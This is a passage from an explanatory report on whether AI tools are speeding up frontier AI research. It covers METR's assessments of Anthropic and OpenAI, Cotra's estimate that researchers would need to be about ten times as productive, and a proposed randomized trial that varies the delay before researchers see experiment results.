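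A similar dispute followed METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining later in November. OpenAI's data showed the loss of its pretrained models improving faster from around March 2026. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not involve AI assistance. In this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research within a few months and use compute that it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but argues that METR should have considered it. This is a good objection, because a backlog of old improvements would produce a one-time burst of progress.

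### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have increased the productivity of researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Ajeya Cotra, who produced the evolution anchor, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes as follows:

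1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because they find better methods. AI assistance speeds up only the search for methods.
2. If the two contributed equally before, each supplied half of the old rate. To double the total while compute grows as before, methods have to supply 1.5 instead of 0.5, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods supplied two-thirds of the old rate, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
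3. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments grows as before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace requires still more. Cotra settles on roughly ten times.

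"Ten times" here means researchers who do everything ten times faster, not ten times as many researchers. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models. The similarity between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers in METR's trial greatly misjudged their own speed.

The same steps give a lower result for Kwa's estimate from lines of code. If coding agents made researchers 2.83 times as productive, methods would improve 1.68 times as fast (the square root of 2.83), and total progress would be 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. That is close to METR's 1.4 with all developers included and to dprkay's guess for much of 2026, but well below 1.9. Part of the difference may come from work other than coding and from better models since the second quarter. The comparison also depends on the square-root rule, which nobody has measured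 for AI research.

Under Cotra's assumptions, AI would have to keep making researchers more productive just to maintain the doubled rate, and would have to raise their productivity even faster for progress to accelerate. A single doubling therefore doesn't show whether the loop will fade, hold steady or accelerate.

Cotra expects better models to raise researchers' productivity further, and thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, partly because METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But that analysis is also among the parts Anthropic removed, and a company can run into a bottleneck only after it has cleared the earlier ones. The next few models will provide better evidence. Anthropic's scores should continue along a straight line at the new slope if the change came from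 adopting reinforcement learning at scale, but the line should keep getting steeper if AI's contribution is growing fast enough to compound.

### A test of faster iteration

Even if the line kept getting steeper, that would not show how much faster iteration contributed. METR compared one company before and after a date, and the company's staff, compute, training methods and AI tools all changed between the two periods. AI tools can also improve research in several ways at once, by shortening each cycle, running more experiments in parallel, and suggesting better experiments.

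A company could separate these effects by changing the delay before researchers see their results. It could assign a large number of similar research projects at random to three groups:

| Group | When researchers see a result | Compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | as soon as the run ends | standard |
| Slow | two days later | standard |
| Slow with more compute | two days later | double |

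All three groups would use the same AI tools and have equally experienced staff. After several months, the company would add each project's changes to the same model, train every version with the same compute, and compare the results on tests the researchers had not used. Comparing the first two groups would show what shorter cycles add at equal compute, while comparing the two slow groups would show the effect of more compute with the same delay.

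Nobody would have to give up AI, so the trial would avoid the main problem with METR's second developer study. It would still need many projects, because a few ideas may account for most of the gains and could end up in any group by chance. The company would also have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because some changes help mainly in large models.
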